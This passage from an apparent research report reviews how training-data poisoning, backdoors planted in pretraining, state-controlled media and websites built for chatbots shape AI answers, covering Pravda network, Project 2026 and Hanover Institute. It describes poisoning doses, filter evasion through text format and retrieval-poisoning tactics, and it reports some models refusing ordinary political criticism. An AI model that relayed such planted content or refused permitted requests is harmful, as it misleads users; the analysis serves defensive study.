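| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
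| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Before tuning, even the lowest rate of planted text clearly shifted the larger models. Tuning then removed most of the effect. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, and the two largest kept under 15%. The 1.3-billion-parameter model kept slightly more at the lower rates, around 18–20%, but with 20 test questions per pair, a remaining shift of two or three points could be noise.

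The figures in the table come from poison written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which developers could filter out quite easily. Graf and colleagues also tried the same questions and answers without labels, which looks more like a comment or an article. The untuned models shifted almost as much as they did with the conversation format. After tuning, the two largest models showed practically no effect.

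The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so the lowest dose of planted text was some 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments. If 0.13% of comments posted at random reached the training data, an attacker would need nearly 8 million attempts to plant that many. This would gain the attacker 11 points before tuning, and perhaps 2 afterwards, on the claim that Boeing is better than Airbus, a question on which the unpoisoned models had hardly any preference.

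Tuning does not always work this well. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, then tuned the models in two stages. The tuned models still leaned towards the planted preferences and factual errors. One replied to a user that Texas is smaller than California. The 2024 study used different tuning data from the other study, larger models and far more poison, about 100 million tokens, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. The effect on models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

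Both experiments used models trained from scratch. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead continued training already trained models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on text about 52 well-known facts, some of it false. The models preferred the wrong answer 5–9% of the time when 10% of that text was false, 27–33% of the time when 50% was false, and over 55% of the time when 90% or more was false.

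The balance of true and false text on a subject seems to matter a great deal, which is a reason to worry about data voids, subjects on which little has been published. A state that publishes nearly everything available on an obscure village controls nearly all of a model's training data about it. However, Churina and colleagues found that models' answers flipped more readily on common facts than on specialised ones at the same level of exposure, so obscurity alone does not make it easy to plant false claims in a model. They also trained the models only on text about the 52 facts, whereas such text would be a tiny part of ordinary training data.

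### What state-linked text is in Common Crawl

DFRLab's audit examines real state-linked material but provides less evidence of its effects. The pro-Kremlin Pravda network helps crawlers by providing a site map of its pages. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab concludes that this concentration will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy.

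That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A single crawl has some 2 billion pages, so 40,000 pages are at most about one in 50,000, or 0.002%, before any filtering. This is close to the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiment, but their poison repeated one claim about one pair of companies, while the Pravda pages cover many subjects. That share is also far below the 0.1% that Zhang, Rando and colleagues used. To reach 0.1%, the 40,000 pages would have to average 25,000 tokens each for every trillion tokens of training data. The pages could still have an effect on a narrow subject that few other sites cover, and DFRLab expects the effect to be greater in languages with less training data.

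Nobody could check this with Llama 3.1 405B, the model DFRLab used, because its training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. Wikipedia may be an indirect route into training data. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links there to 162 of the network's sites. The Wikipedia sentences that cite these sites may repeat their claims, even though the links do not include the pages' text.

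The audit has better evidence for an older article. In January 2023 the Russian state broadcaster RT published a piece promoting the Kremlin's false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl archived it at least 17 times that year. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of the article, the model continued it almost word for word. A model can hardly do this without having been trained on the text, so state propaganda got through Meta's filters and into the weights. DFRLab suggests that the model memorised the article so well because it was archived repeatedly.

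The effect on users is less clear. DFRLab tested the base version of the model, which continues whatever text it receives, and a model that can reproduce an article will not necessarily present its claims as true when a user asks a question. DFRLab did not report testing the model with questions. RT also wrote for human readers in 2023, and the audit contains no evidence that RT had AI models in mind.

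Unlike the RT article, the Doppelgänger pages left no trace in the model's completions. Glassbridge's websites load their articles by script, so Common Crawl archived the pages without the article text. Adverts fail to reach training data for the same reason. The press releases on Glassbridge's sites load without a script, and the model completed one almost word for word. That release, from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, promoted a documentary about the Iraq War. However, companies send press releases to many websites, so the model may have learned it from another site.

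### Whether retraining is the only cure

Graf and colleagues' results count against DFRLab's claim that a full retrain is "the only fix" once harmful content is in a model's weights. Their tuning was not designed to remove the planted preferences and contained nothing about them, yet it removed most of the effect in the larger models. A developer who knew about a planted claim could presumably remove more of the effect by tuning against it. Tuning may suppress a preference without erasing it, and somebody who later retunes an open-weight model might bring it back, but the difference would not matter to most users.

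DFRLab is closer to the truth about backdoors. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, hidden behaviour planted in pretraining survived three stages of clean later training, and more strongly as the models grew from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. Graf and colleagues found the opposite for preferences. One plausible explanation is that tuning on ordinary conversations changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about cars, but not how it responds to a trigger. If so, tuning is a reasonable remedy for slanted answers but a poor one for backdoors, especially since the developer may not know one is there.

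Companies regularly train new models, but retraining helps only if the data changes too. A new model trained on the same unfiltered archive would learn the planted text again.

### Filtering and auditing

The simplest filter is a list of banned websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde used one for its open-weight model. Tilde removed websites on lists of domains linked to propaganda, many of which are banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text. It then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by topic and deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents. The method is effective at removing propaganda on those subjects, but it also removes honest writing about them, including anything by Russian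 critics of the war.

Blocklists miss a lot of propaganda because it spreads beyond the sites that produce it. For *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages according to whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, since many were on mainstream sites. The best language model did better, with a score of 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such page with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook pages about a narrative for pages that supported it. The study used search results rather than training data, but a developer filtering a web crawl would face the same problem on a far larger scale.

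Standard quality filters are not a reliable defence against planted text, because they check what a page looks like and not whether it is true. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested them on the output of Poison Fountain, a service run by opponents of AI that feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. About two thirds of the code was faulty, yet 93.6% of all the code passed the filters of a well-known code dataset, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. C4's filters passed 50.8% of the text, FineWeb's passed 13.0%, and a third dataset's passed only 0.1%. The filters that removed the text did so because of its format. In a separate test on generated nonsense, removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs cut the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%.

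Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also found deliberately bad text in FineWeb, a released training dataset. It came from Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. They searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one Nepenthes page, out of 36 that Common Crawl had captured in the same period. The text was harmless nonsense with no link to any state, but it actually reached a training dataset by the route that Graf and colleagues only simulated.

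How good a filter has to be depends on the attack. Suppose a state plants 10,000 pages and a filter catches 95% of them. The remaining 500 are twice as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their backdoor, which is why *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters would need to catch nearly everything. The same filter could be quite useful against propaganda. If half the text on a subject were false, the filter would cut the false share to about 5%, below the lowest level Churina and colleagues tested. But in Graf and colleagues' largest model, a tenfold cut in poison, from 0.01% to 0.001%, reduced the shift before tuning only from 19 points to 11.

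Developers can also filter text by its source. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the article above them, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing successive crawls to spot text that outsiders have added. Website owners could help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. About 85% of the pages with comments used WordPress, so changing its default settings might do more than thousands of site owners changing their own settings separately.

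DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl before training, mainly to help smaller developers and developers of open-weight models, who rely more on public data and filter it less. An audit would work well against the Pravda network's own domains, because anyone can search Common Crawl's index for a known website. Comments scattered across ordinary sites would be hard to find this way, and so would text from a service like Poison Fountain, which writes new text for every request and so leaves no repeated passage to search for.

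Auditing training data cannot show whether planted text affected the model. To study such effects, Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training data and check which ones remain in the finished model. This would provide evidence from models as large as those people use, which none of the experiments so far has done.

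## How state-controlled media changes what models say

Unlike the attacker assumed in data-poisoning experiments, a government that controls its country's press could change AI models without meaning to, because developers train on what its newspapers print and can't train on what its censors suppress. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) provides the most thorough evidence for this. It reports six studies, most of them about China, and argues that state media control already affects commercial chatbots' answers.

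### Official phrasing in the training data

In the first study, Waight and colleagues looked for state-coordinated Chinese media in CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset derived from Common Crawl. They compared the dataset's Chinese documents with news scripted by China's Publicity Department and with text from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app.

*How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the paper's companion website, describes the matching method. Software split each document into five-word sequences and scored its overlap with the official articles from 0 to 1, counting 0.2 or more as a match. If every sequence counts equally, two documents of the same length reach 0.2 when they share about a fifth of their sequences, so a page that only quotes part of an official statement could match.

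About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text and 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents containing politically important keywords, such as the names of leaders, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news sites. This fits the account that Brandon Stewart, one of the paper's authors, gives in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026). He says the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary information.

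A count of official websites therefore misses most official text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) identified state media by web address in FineWeb-2, another dataset built from Common Crawl, and found that they supplied 0.2% of its Chinese pages. The two results agree fairly well, since 12% of 1.64% is also about 0.2%, though the datasets and lists of sites differ.

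AI companies rarely disclose their training data, so in the second study Waight and colleagues tested commercial models indirectly. They gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first half of distinctive official phrases and asked the models to continue. According to *Memorization Evidence*, also on the companion site, a completion counted if it differed from the original by less than 40%, measured in edits. The models completed 3–10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from general Chinese web text.

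This is good evidence that the models were trained on official text, but official Chinese is formulaic, so a model may sometimes predict the end of a slogan it never memorised. Reciting a slogan also doesn't show that a model will endorse it, just as continuing an RT article for DFRLab didn't show that Llama would endorse the article.

### Further training on official news

To test how official text affects a model, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that they could retrain because its weights are open, and whose original training data included little or no Chinese state media. They trained separate copies further on scripted news, on other news from state-controlled outlets, or on general Chinese web pages from CulturaX. They then compared each copy's answers about Chinese politics with those of the base model.

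After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the retrained model gave the more favourable answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. After 64,000 articles, the change was obvious in individual answers. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the base model answered that it was, while the retrained model answered that China was a democracy and that its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy".

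The comparison between the three kinds of text matters more than the 80%. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* shows that all three made answers more favourable to the government. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by other state news and then general web text. Scripted news should have had no special effect if Chinese text were favourable simply because its writers liked their country. The general web text, from CulturaX, is an imperfect control because it contains official text too. Its effect may come partly from that text and partly from the views of ordinary writers.

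The experiment reveals little about the size of the effect in a commercial model. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* urges caution because recently added documents influence a model more than older ones. The retraining data also contained a high proportion of official news, which is a small part of a normal dataset. Graf and colleagues' results suggest that later tuning could remove much of the effect. The 80% figure also measures only how often answers became more favourable, so a slightly warmer adjective counts the same as calling an autocracy a democracy.

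The effect spread to other languages, most of all to those with similar writing systems, such as Japanese and traditional Chinese. Taiwan uses traditional characters, so news written for readers in mainland China could affect the answers models give people in Taiwan.

### The same question in two languages

The fourth and fifth studies tested whether commercial models describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, as they should if they learned from official Chinese text. In a blind comparison of GPT-3.5's answers to questions about China, nine people judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the result was close to chance, so GPT-3.5 wasn't simply more positive in Chinese.

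Language models also acted as judges, which allowed many more comparisons. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the Chinese answer won 68.8% of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The gap also appeared with questions that real users had asked chatbots or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, so it was not an artefact of the researchers' choice of questions. It extended to questions about Russia and North Korea as well. Chinese state media usually cover both governments favourably, which may explain why the result differed from that for other questions not about China.

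In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked beyond China, at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Unlike text in Spanish or Arabic, text in these languages comes mostly from one country. They asked four models 6,051 questions about the countries' leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. The less free a country's press was, the more the local-language answers favoured its government. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages differed little, and some of the local-language ones were slightly less favourable.

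The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. By the time it was published, the companies had essentially retired every model in it, so the team repeated the tests on newer ones. *Model Audit* covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each of which answered 828 questions in both languages. All nine were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. The new audit also improved the judging by using a panel of six models from different developers. In the original audit, GPT-4o judged OpenAI's models and Claude Opus judged Anthropic's, so each of these two models graded its own answers.

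In the original audit, refusals went to the judge like any other answer and usually lost, so a model that declined to discuss a leader in English could appear to favour that leader in Chinese. The new audit dropped every question that a model refused in either language, and the gap remained.

*Cross-National Audit* shows that the relationship with press freedom also held in the newer models. They completed more of the official phrases, but the team had given them different instructions, so the increase is hard to interpret.

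The team found DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China of all the models in both languages, but comparing its Chinese and English answers can miss this. Its Chinese answer about China was judged more favourable only 59% of the time, close to an even split, because its English answers already praised the Chinese system. Chinese developers must also follow domestic political rules, so DeepSeek's answers may reflect those rules as well as its training text.

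### Why it takes all six studies

Waight and colleagues say that no single study proves their case. The first finds official text in an open dataset, but a company might filter it out. The second suggests that companies did not filter out all of it, but does not show that it changed any answers. In the third, official text changes the answers of a small, old model. The two audits in Chinese and English find the predicted gap in commercial models but can't identify its cause. The last study finds a similar pattern in other countries, but the pattern's correlation with press freedom is the only evidence there that state media causes it.

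The evidence is weakest where it extends the findings from the retrained Llama to the commercial models. A decisive test would be to train two large models on the same data, but with official text removed from one dataset. Outsiders cannot do this with ChatGPT or Claude, and developers have not published such a test.

Without it, other explanations for the gap remain possible. The English answers may be the slanted ones, since the audits compare answers only with each other, not with the truth. English-language newspapers write more harshly about Turkmenistan than about Norway, mostly with good reason. Even if Turkmen text were neutral, that harsher coverage could make answers in Turkmen look favourable to the regime by comparison. The experiment with Llama is evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, but only for China.

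Writers may also take their own country's side without government pressure. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that Greek documents may more often support Greece's position on the Aegean islands, and Turkish documents Turkey's. But patriotism is probably not the main cause, because countries with a free press mostly don't show a similar gap.

The language of a prompt affects models' answers on many subjects that have little to do with any particular government. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including renewable energy. It measured where each model's neutral text fell between the same model's arguments for and against a position. The prompt's language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model. A difference between answers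 in two languages is therefore weak evidence of state influence on its own. The correlation with press freedom is stronger evidence, because it predicts in which languages the answers should favour the local government.

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) mentions the wording of translations and models' weaker ability in some languages as other possible causes. Weaker ability could help explain the results for the 37 countries if a model gives bland praise in languages it handles badly. This explanation is less convincing for Chinese, which has far more training text.

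The language of a prompt does not always make much difference to a model's answers. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) found only marginal differences when models were prompted in English, Russian, French or Chinese. Its prompts set pairs of countries, such as the United States and China, against each other. How much language matters may depend on the type of question.

A chatbot might also flatter Chinese speakers by telling them what they probably want to hear. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this by telling models the user's nationality before asking about international conflicts, and the answers shifted only slightly. Flattery is therefore probably not the main cause, though the language of a question may be a stronger cue than a stated nationality.

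Developers' caution can also protect governments from criticism. Osmonbekov reports that Meta's Oversight Board asked ten models for material criticising political leaders. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14% of those about freer countries. The board ran the tests from Australia, where those restrictions do not apply. Google's Gemini 3 Pro often cited laws against insulting the monarch when it refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none of the political requests. This difference between two models from the same company suggests that developers' choices matter as well as the web text. But legal caution can't easily explain the gap in the newer audit, which counted only questions the model answered in both languages.

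### Languages with few other sources

State media should matter most in languages with little other text. Li and colleagues found that state media supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. These figures include independent public broadcasters, and governments control the outlets behind only 58.5% of the Uyghur state-media pages. Their database counts the US Agency for Global Media as government-controlled, and that agency funds Radio Free Asia, which has long published in Uyghur and criticised Beijing. The Uyghur pages may therefore include the views of two opposed governments.

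Li and colleagues also tested how retrieving state media affects a model's answers. They asked four older models which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. Giving a model articles from one country's state media moved its answers towards that country's claims, especially when the articles were in English. When the models could draw on state media from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but less accurate when judged against Wikipedia.

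### Influence without intent

Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had set out to influence AI models, and they consider the influence indirect and probably unintended. Chinese officials were scripting news for domestic readers long before chatbots existed. On the four-level scale, the studies show that official text entered an open dataset and provide good evidence that it affects models' output. They do not show that anyone tried to influence AI or that any harm resulted.

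Censorship can change what models say even when the state publishes no propaganda. Bergmanis and colleagues point out that Russia's 2023 expansion of its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda" effectively criminalised dissent from the state's position, so the Russian text that remains on the subject is one-sided. Removing official articles from the training data would not restore the criticism that people were afraid to publish.

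A rise in government-controlled media's share of web crawl data can look like a deliberate campaign but have an innocent cause. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English web crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp rise after mid-2024 to independent publishers blocking web crawlers. The number of pages from government-controlled outlets changed much less. State media of all kinds made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025.

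Investigators would need evidence of purpose to show that influence had become a campaign. This could be an order telling newspapers to write for AI crawlers, a propaganda budget judged by chatbots' answers, or a government offer to give foreign developers free training data full of official news. China's June 2026 plan to build training datasets by 2028 covers fields such as manufacturing, energy and healthcare, and responds to a shortage of good data for Chinese developers (The Next Web, 2026), so it is not evidence of such a purpose.

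States have a reason to try this route, however, because a government that controls its press already pays for the articles, and other websites already copy them. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports a warning from Waight and colleagues that states might exploit it "strategically" in future. But in the Llama experiment, official Chinese news had a stronger effect on answers in Chinese than in English. Publishing more of it would therefore be a poor way to influence Americans, but a better way to reach Chinese speakers abroad who use foreign chatbots to escape censorship.

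## Websites built for chatbots to find

Text planted for training has no effect until a new model is trained on it, and filters may remove it first. A page planted for a chatbot to find through search can influence its answers within a day, as Germain's hot-dog joke did. *GEO for Geopolitics*, a 2026 report by Miller, Perry and Devine for the British think tank Demos, calls retrieval poisoning "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical term for retrieval. Leaked files and public filings now tie both Russia and Israel to websites meant to influence chatbots. For some other campaigns, researchers have had to infer the purpose from how the websites look.

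### From a question to an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a Danish F-16 pilot died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The model turns the question into a short search query and sends it to a search engine. According to the Washington think tank FDD (2026), Claude uses Brave, Gemini uses Google's index, and OpenAI has used a mixture of Bing and Google. The engine returns a ranked list of pages. The model reads a few of them as part of its input, alongside the user's question, and writes an answer from those pages and from what it learned in training.

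An attacker needs a page that ranks high enough in search results for the chatbot to open it, with text that the chatbot will repeat. Neither requires access to the chatbot's internal systems. Unlike someone poisoning training data, the attacker can also check the result by asking the chatbot a relevant question, then rewrite the page and try again the next day.

The pages a chatbot's search finds depend partly on the language of the question. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* put the same questions to chatbots in several languages in September 2026. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. Policy Genome cautions that a page's presence in the results does not prove that the model read it.

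A chatbot can also use sources that it doesn't link to. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so GDI's researchers had to work out the sources from the text of the answers.

Newspapers unintentionally make the attacker's job easier. According to FDD, much of the prominent Western press is behind paywalls, and most major newspapers block AI companies from crawling their sites to stop them training on articles without payment. State media are free to read, so chatbots often send people there instead.

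### Data voids and repeated stories

Lawfare describes how Russian state media invented the Danish pilot Jepp Hansen after the strike on Kryvyi Rih, and calls the case a textbook example of a data void. As with the capture of Volnoye, other newspapers had nothing to report, so at first anyone who searched for his name would have found mostly the invented story.

This is why invented names and obscure villages work well for an attacker. A page about Jepp Hansen had almost no competition, so even a badly made website could rank first, whereas a planted page about who started the war in Ukraine competes with many thousands of others. The advantage may not last, because a single good fact-check gives the chatbot another source to use.

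An attacker can also publish one story on many sites. A claim is more credible when several newspapers have checked it separately, but a chatbot may not detect that four of its five sources copied the fifth.

The Cipher Brief's *AI Summaries Are Susceptible to Manipulation* describes how Storm-1516, a Russian operation, does this. A fake witness, often in an AI-generated video, tells a story that is hard to check. Small blogs and Telegram channels repeat it in several languages. Less careful Western outlets then pick it up without mentioning where it came from. A chatbot that summarises those later articles gives the user no hint of a Russian source.

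### Generative engine optimisation

Companies have long paid specialists to move their websites up search results. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the equivalent for chatbots, making them more likely to find, cite or summarise a client's material. Miller (2026), in *AI Manipulation*, counts more than 50 GEO companies and gives a projection that the market will grow from about $1 billion in 2025 to over $17 billion by 2034.

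One of the sellers is Piro, a New York media company. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* quotes its advertising for a service called AI Story Optimization. Piro offers to map the sources that models draw on, such as Reddit threads, YouTube transcripts and product reviews, and to score each by how much it affects chatbots' answers about the client. It then looks for places where the client's story is thin or missing, which are in effect data voids, and fills them.

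Other firms test their pages before relying on them. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes how a team working for Israel built a mock AI platform to check whether it drew on the team's websites. The team found that the platform was most likely to use material based on solid sources. A page written for chatbots may therefore contain mostly accurate facts, selected to favour the client.

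Most GEO is ordinary marketing, not manipulation. A hotel, for example, may want chatbots to get its prices right. Carl Miller of Demos told Euronews that the think tank does not accuse GEO companies of waging information warfare for states (Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*), but he worries that hostile states could easily use the industry's skills.

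### The Pravda network

In February 2024 Viginum, the French government's service for countering foreign information operations, exposed a group of pro-Russian websites that it called Portal Kombat. The Pravda network is the part aimed at audiences abroad. The American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) summarises Viginum's findings and adds its own. The first five sites posted more than 150,000 articles in under three months. Software copied all of them from Russian media and Telegram channels and translated them. By early 2025 the network had grown to 97 sites.

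To estimate the network's output, the researchers counted the articles published on ten randomly chosen sites over 48 hours. They found 2,134, or about 213 per site, which comes to more than 3.6 million articles a year across all 97 sites. The estimate is rough because the Serbian-language site supplied more than half of the sample, while the Guinea-Bissau site supplied three articles. The American Sunlight Project thinks the true total is higher, since the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The US site alone published 3,474 articles in 48 hours in January.

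Hardly anyone reads these sites. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average. If it published at January's rate that month, it put out more than 50 articles for every visit. Half of the network's Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites have no search function, and scrolling sometimes fails. A Chinese article misspelled BRICS as "BRIKS", an error left over from the Russian.

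The American Sunlight Project concluded that the sites' most likely audience was software, including the crawlers that gather text for language models. It also considered two other motives, which could apply at the same time. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and other publishers come across the material, or to make people believe a claim by showing it to them in several places.

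The best argument that the sites were built for chatbots is their lack of readers. The other evidence is weaker. The researchers note that the network began in February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, but DFRLab dates the wider Portal Kombat network to 2014, when nobody was writing for chatbots. Viginum found that the sites used search engine optimisation, but this could also be aimed at people. A website may also be neglected just because it is run cheaply, particularly if somebody pays its operators by the article.

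Wikipedia's links to the network don't settle the question either. Most of the links DFRLab found led to crimea-news.com, one of the network's oldest sites, and nearly half were on the Russian-language Wikipedia. Some editors probably took crimea-news.com for a local news site.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) challenges the grooming theory, arguing that chatbots refer to Kremlin disinformation because of gaps in the available information, not because anyone has manipulated them. The two explanations are compatible, since an operator can fill a gap on purpose. But the paper is right that a citation does not reveal a motive. A chatbot that found no other source would cite a Pravda page even if the page's operators had never thought about chatbots.

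### Project 2026

The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, for supporting disinformation directed by the Kremlin. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026), a Bloomberg report, draws on 73 leaked files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. The files describe Project 2026, the company's plan to use imitation Wikipedias, news outlets and fake think tanks to shape what people and chatbots find.

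The German part of the plan set a target of "training" six AI platforms a month on edited articles. An outside agency cannot train ChatGPT, so "training" probably means getting chatbots to use the articles.

Press accounts differ on whether the agency had already built 200,000 web pages for Germany. Zaikova, summarising the Bloomberg story for the Ukrainian outlet Babel, wrote that the agency planned to create them. Baker and Bengani, who had seen the planning document dated 15 January, reported that it described the pages as already created. Their account of the document is more reliable, but the document itself may be inaccurate. It named no websites, so outsiders could not count the pages, and a contractor has reasons to exaggerate its work. The number would also mean little if software had copied most of the pages unaltered from Wikipedia.

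The evidence that such sites were built is firmer for Armenia. A proposal dated 14 April described a site "cloned" from Wikipedia. The site's editors would see which pages drew the most readers and insert Russian narratives there. Baker and Bengani found three websites with pages on Armenia copied from Russian-language Wikipedia. The sites' hosting provider suspended them on 9 June, two days after Armenia's election. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan won decisively despite Russian efforts to spread false stories about him.

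The link between those sites and the agency is circumstantial. The proposal called for hosting in Turkey to hide the Russian connection, and the company hosting one of the sites had an office there. Websites run by a group that works with the agency also credited their pictures to that site. However, all three sites were registered in January, three months before the date on the proposal, so the proposal may have been to expand work already under way.

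The files themselves are probably genuine, although most carry no logo. European officials and researchers recognised the content and style from an earlier leak. The reporters used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed. Nearly all of them were on a single Russian address that also appears in the files. In the chats, a Kremlin official, Sofia Zakharova, discusses funding and approvals, so the state did more than tolerate a private firm.

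Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, doubts that a copy of Wikipedia can succeed, because it goes out of date without many editors. This is a serious problem for a site meant to attract 5,000 visitors a day, like the one in the Armenian proposal. It matters less if the aim is for a chatbot to find one page on a subject that nobody else has covered.

### The Foundation to Battle Injustice

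Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin created the Foundation to Battle Injustice in 2021. It presents itself as a human rights charity, and the United States and the EU have sanctioned it. Miller and colleagues examined how its web pages were set up and tested how five chatbot models handled its claims, including the claim that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. All five models cited the foundation favourably at least some of the time.

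According to Miller's summary, 98% of the audited pages let AI crawlers take unlimited text. The articles were dense with statistics, rarely hedged, and attributed claims to invented chains of sources, all of which models tend to wrongly treat as signs of authority. The models cited the foundation's material through 437 different links, on sites that reinforced one another. This makes one source look like many, which Miller calls synthetic laundering.

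It is less clear whether the operators designed all this for chatbots. Websites are normally open to crawlers unless they restrict them, so the 98% would be more informative if compared with the figure for genuine charities. Confident prose full of numbers persuades people as well as chatbots. The copying also predates the current interest in GEO. Recorded Future (2024) found that CopyCop, a network of websites with AI-generated articles, was amplifying the foundation's content while focusing on that year's American elections, where voters were the obvious audience.

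### Israel's contracts and the Hanover Institute

The clearest statement of intent is in an Israeli contract. In September 2025 Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, registered a company called Clock Tower X to work for Israel's foreign ministry. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) quotes the contract, which promises websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*, Parscale later confirmed the use of websites to influence chatbots and pointed out that the public filings disclosed it.

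The Quincy Institute's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) puts the contract at $46.5 million. Only part of that can be for chatbots, since the contract also covers TikTok, podcasts and other media, with a target of 50 million views a month. Most of the websites had a few hundred visitors a month. This lends some support to the American Sunlight Project's reasoning about Pravda, because these websites had very few readers and were meant for machines.

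The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is a newer Israeli-funded project run by Piro. It published 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, between 6 and 14 August 2026, according to a Guardian investigation described in *124 reports in nine days* (Wullman, 2026). Nearly every headline is a question that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?". The institute names no researchers, gives no address and apparently does not exist as a legal entity.

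The reports cite real organisations, including Amnesty International and UN agencies, and slant the material in how they frame it. For instance, when human rights groups accuse Israel of genocide or apartheid, the reports repeatedly add that no court has given a final verdict.

Hanover discloses who pays for it. Piro registered as a foreign agent with the US Justice Department and files copies of the reports there. A notice at the foot of the website names the Israeli government's advertising agency, and Hanover says it does not claim to be independent or neutral. But someone who gets Hanover's argument from a chatbot will learn who funded it only if the chatbot's answer includes that information.

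404 Media describes two invoices in the filings, for $900,000 and $100,000. The Jerusalem Post calls them work orders, which do not prove that Israel paid the full amounts or that all of the money was for Hanover. The larger order included $400,000 for video production, which has little to do with a website of written reports.

The filings are also less explicit about chatbots than Parscale's contract, and Piro listed its audience as the general public. But Hanover's website has an llms.txt file, a page in a simple format that language models can read easily. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) adds that Piro built the site on a commercial platform that promises to get content cited by chatbots. Together with Piro's own advertising, these details leave little doubt that the site was meant for chatbots to find. In journalists' tests, ChatGPT and Perplexity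 cited Hanover, while Claude and Gemini did not.

| Campaign | Link to a government | Evidence that chatbots were an intended audience |
|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Copies Russian state media | Inferred from huge output, few readers and poor design |
| Project 2026 | Leaked chats with a Kremlin official | Written target of "training" six AI platforms a month |
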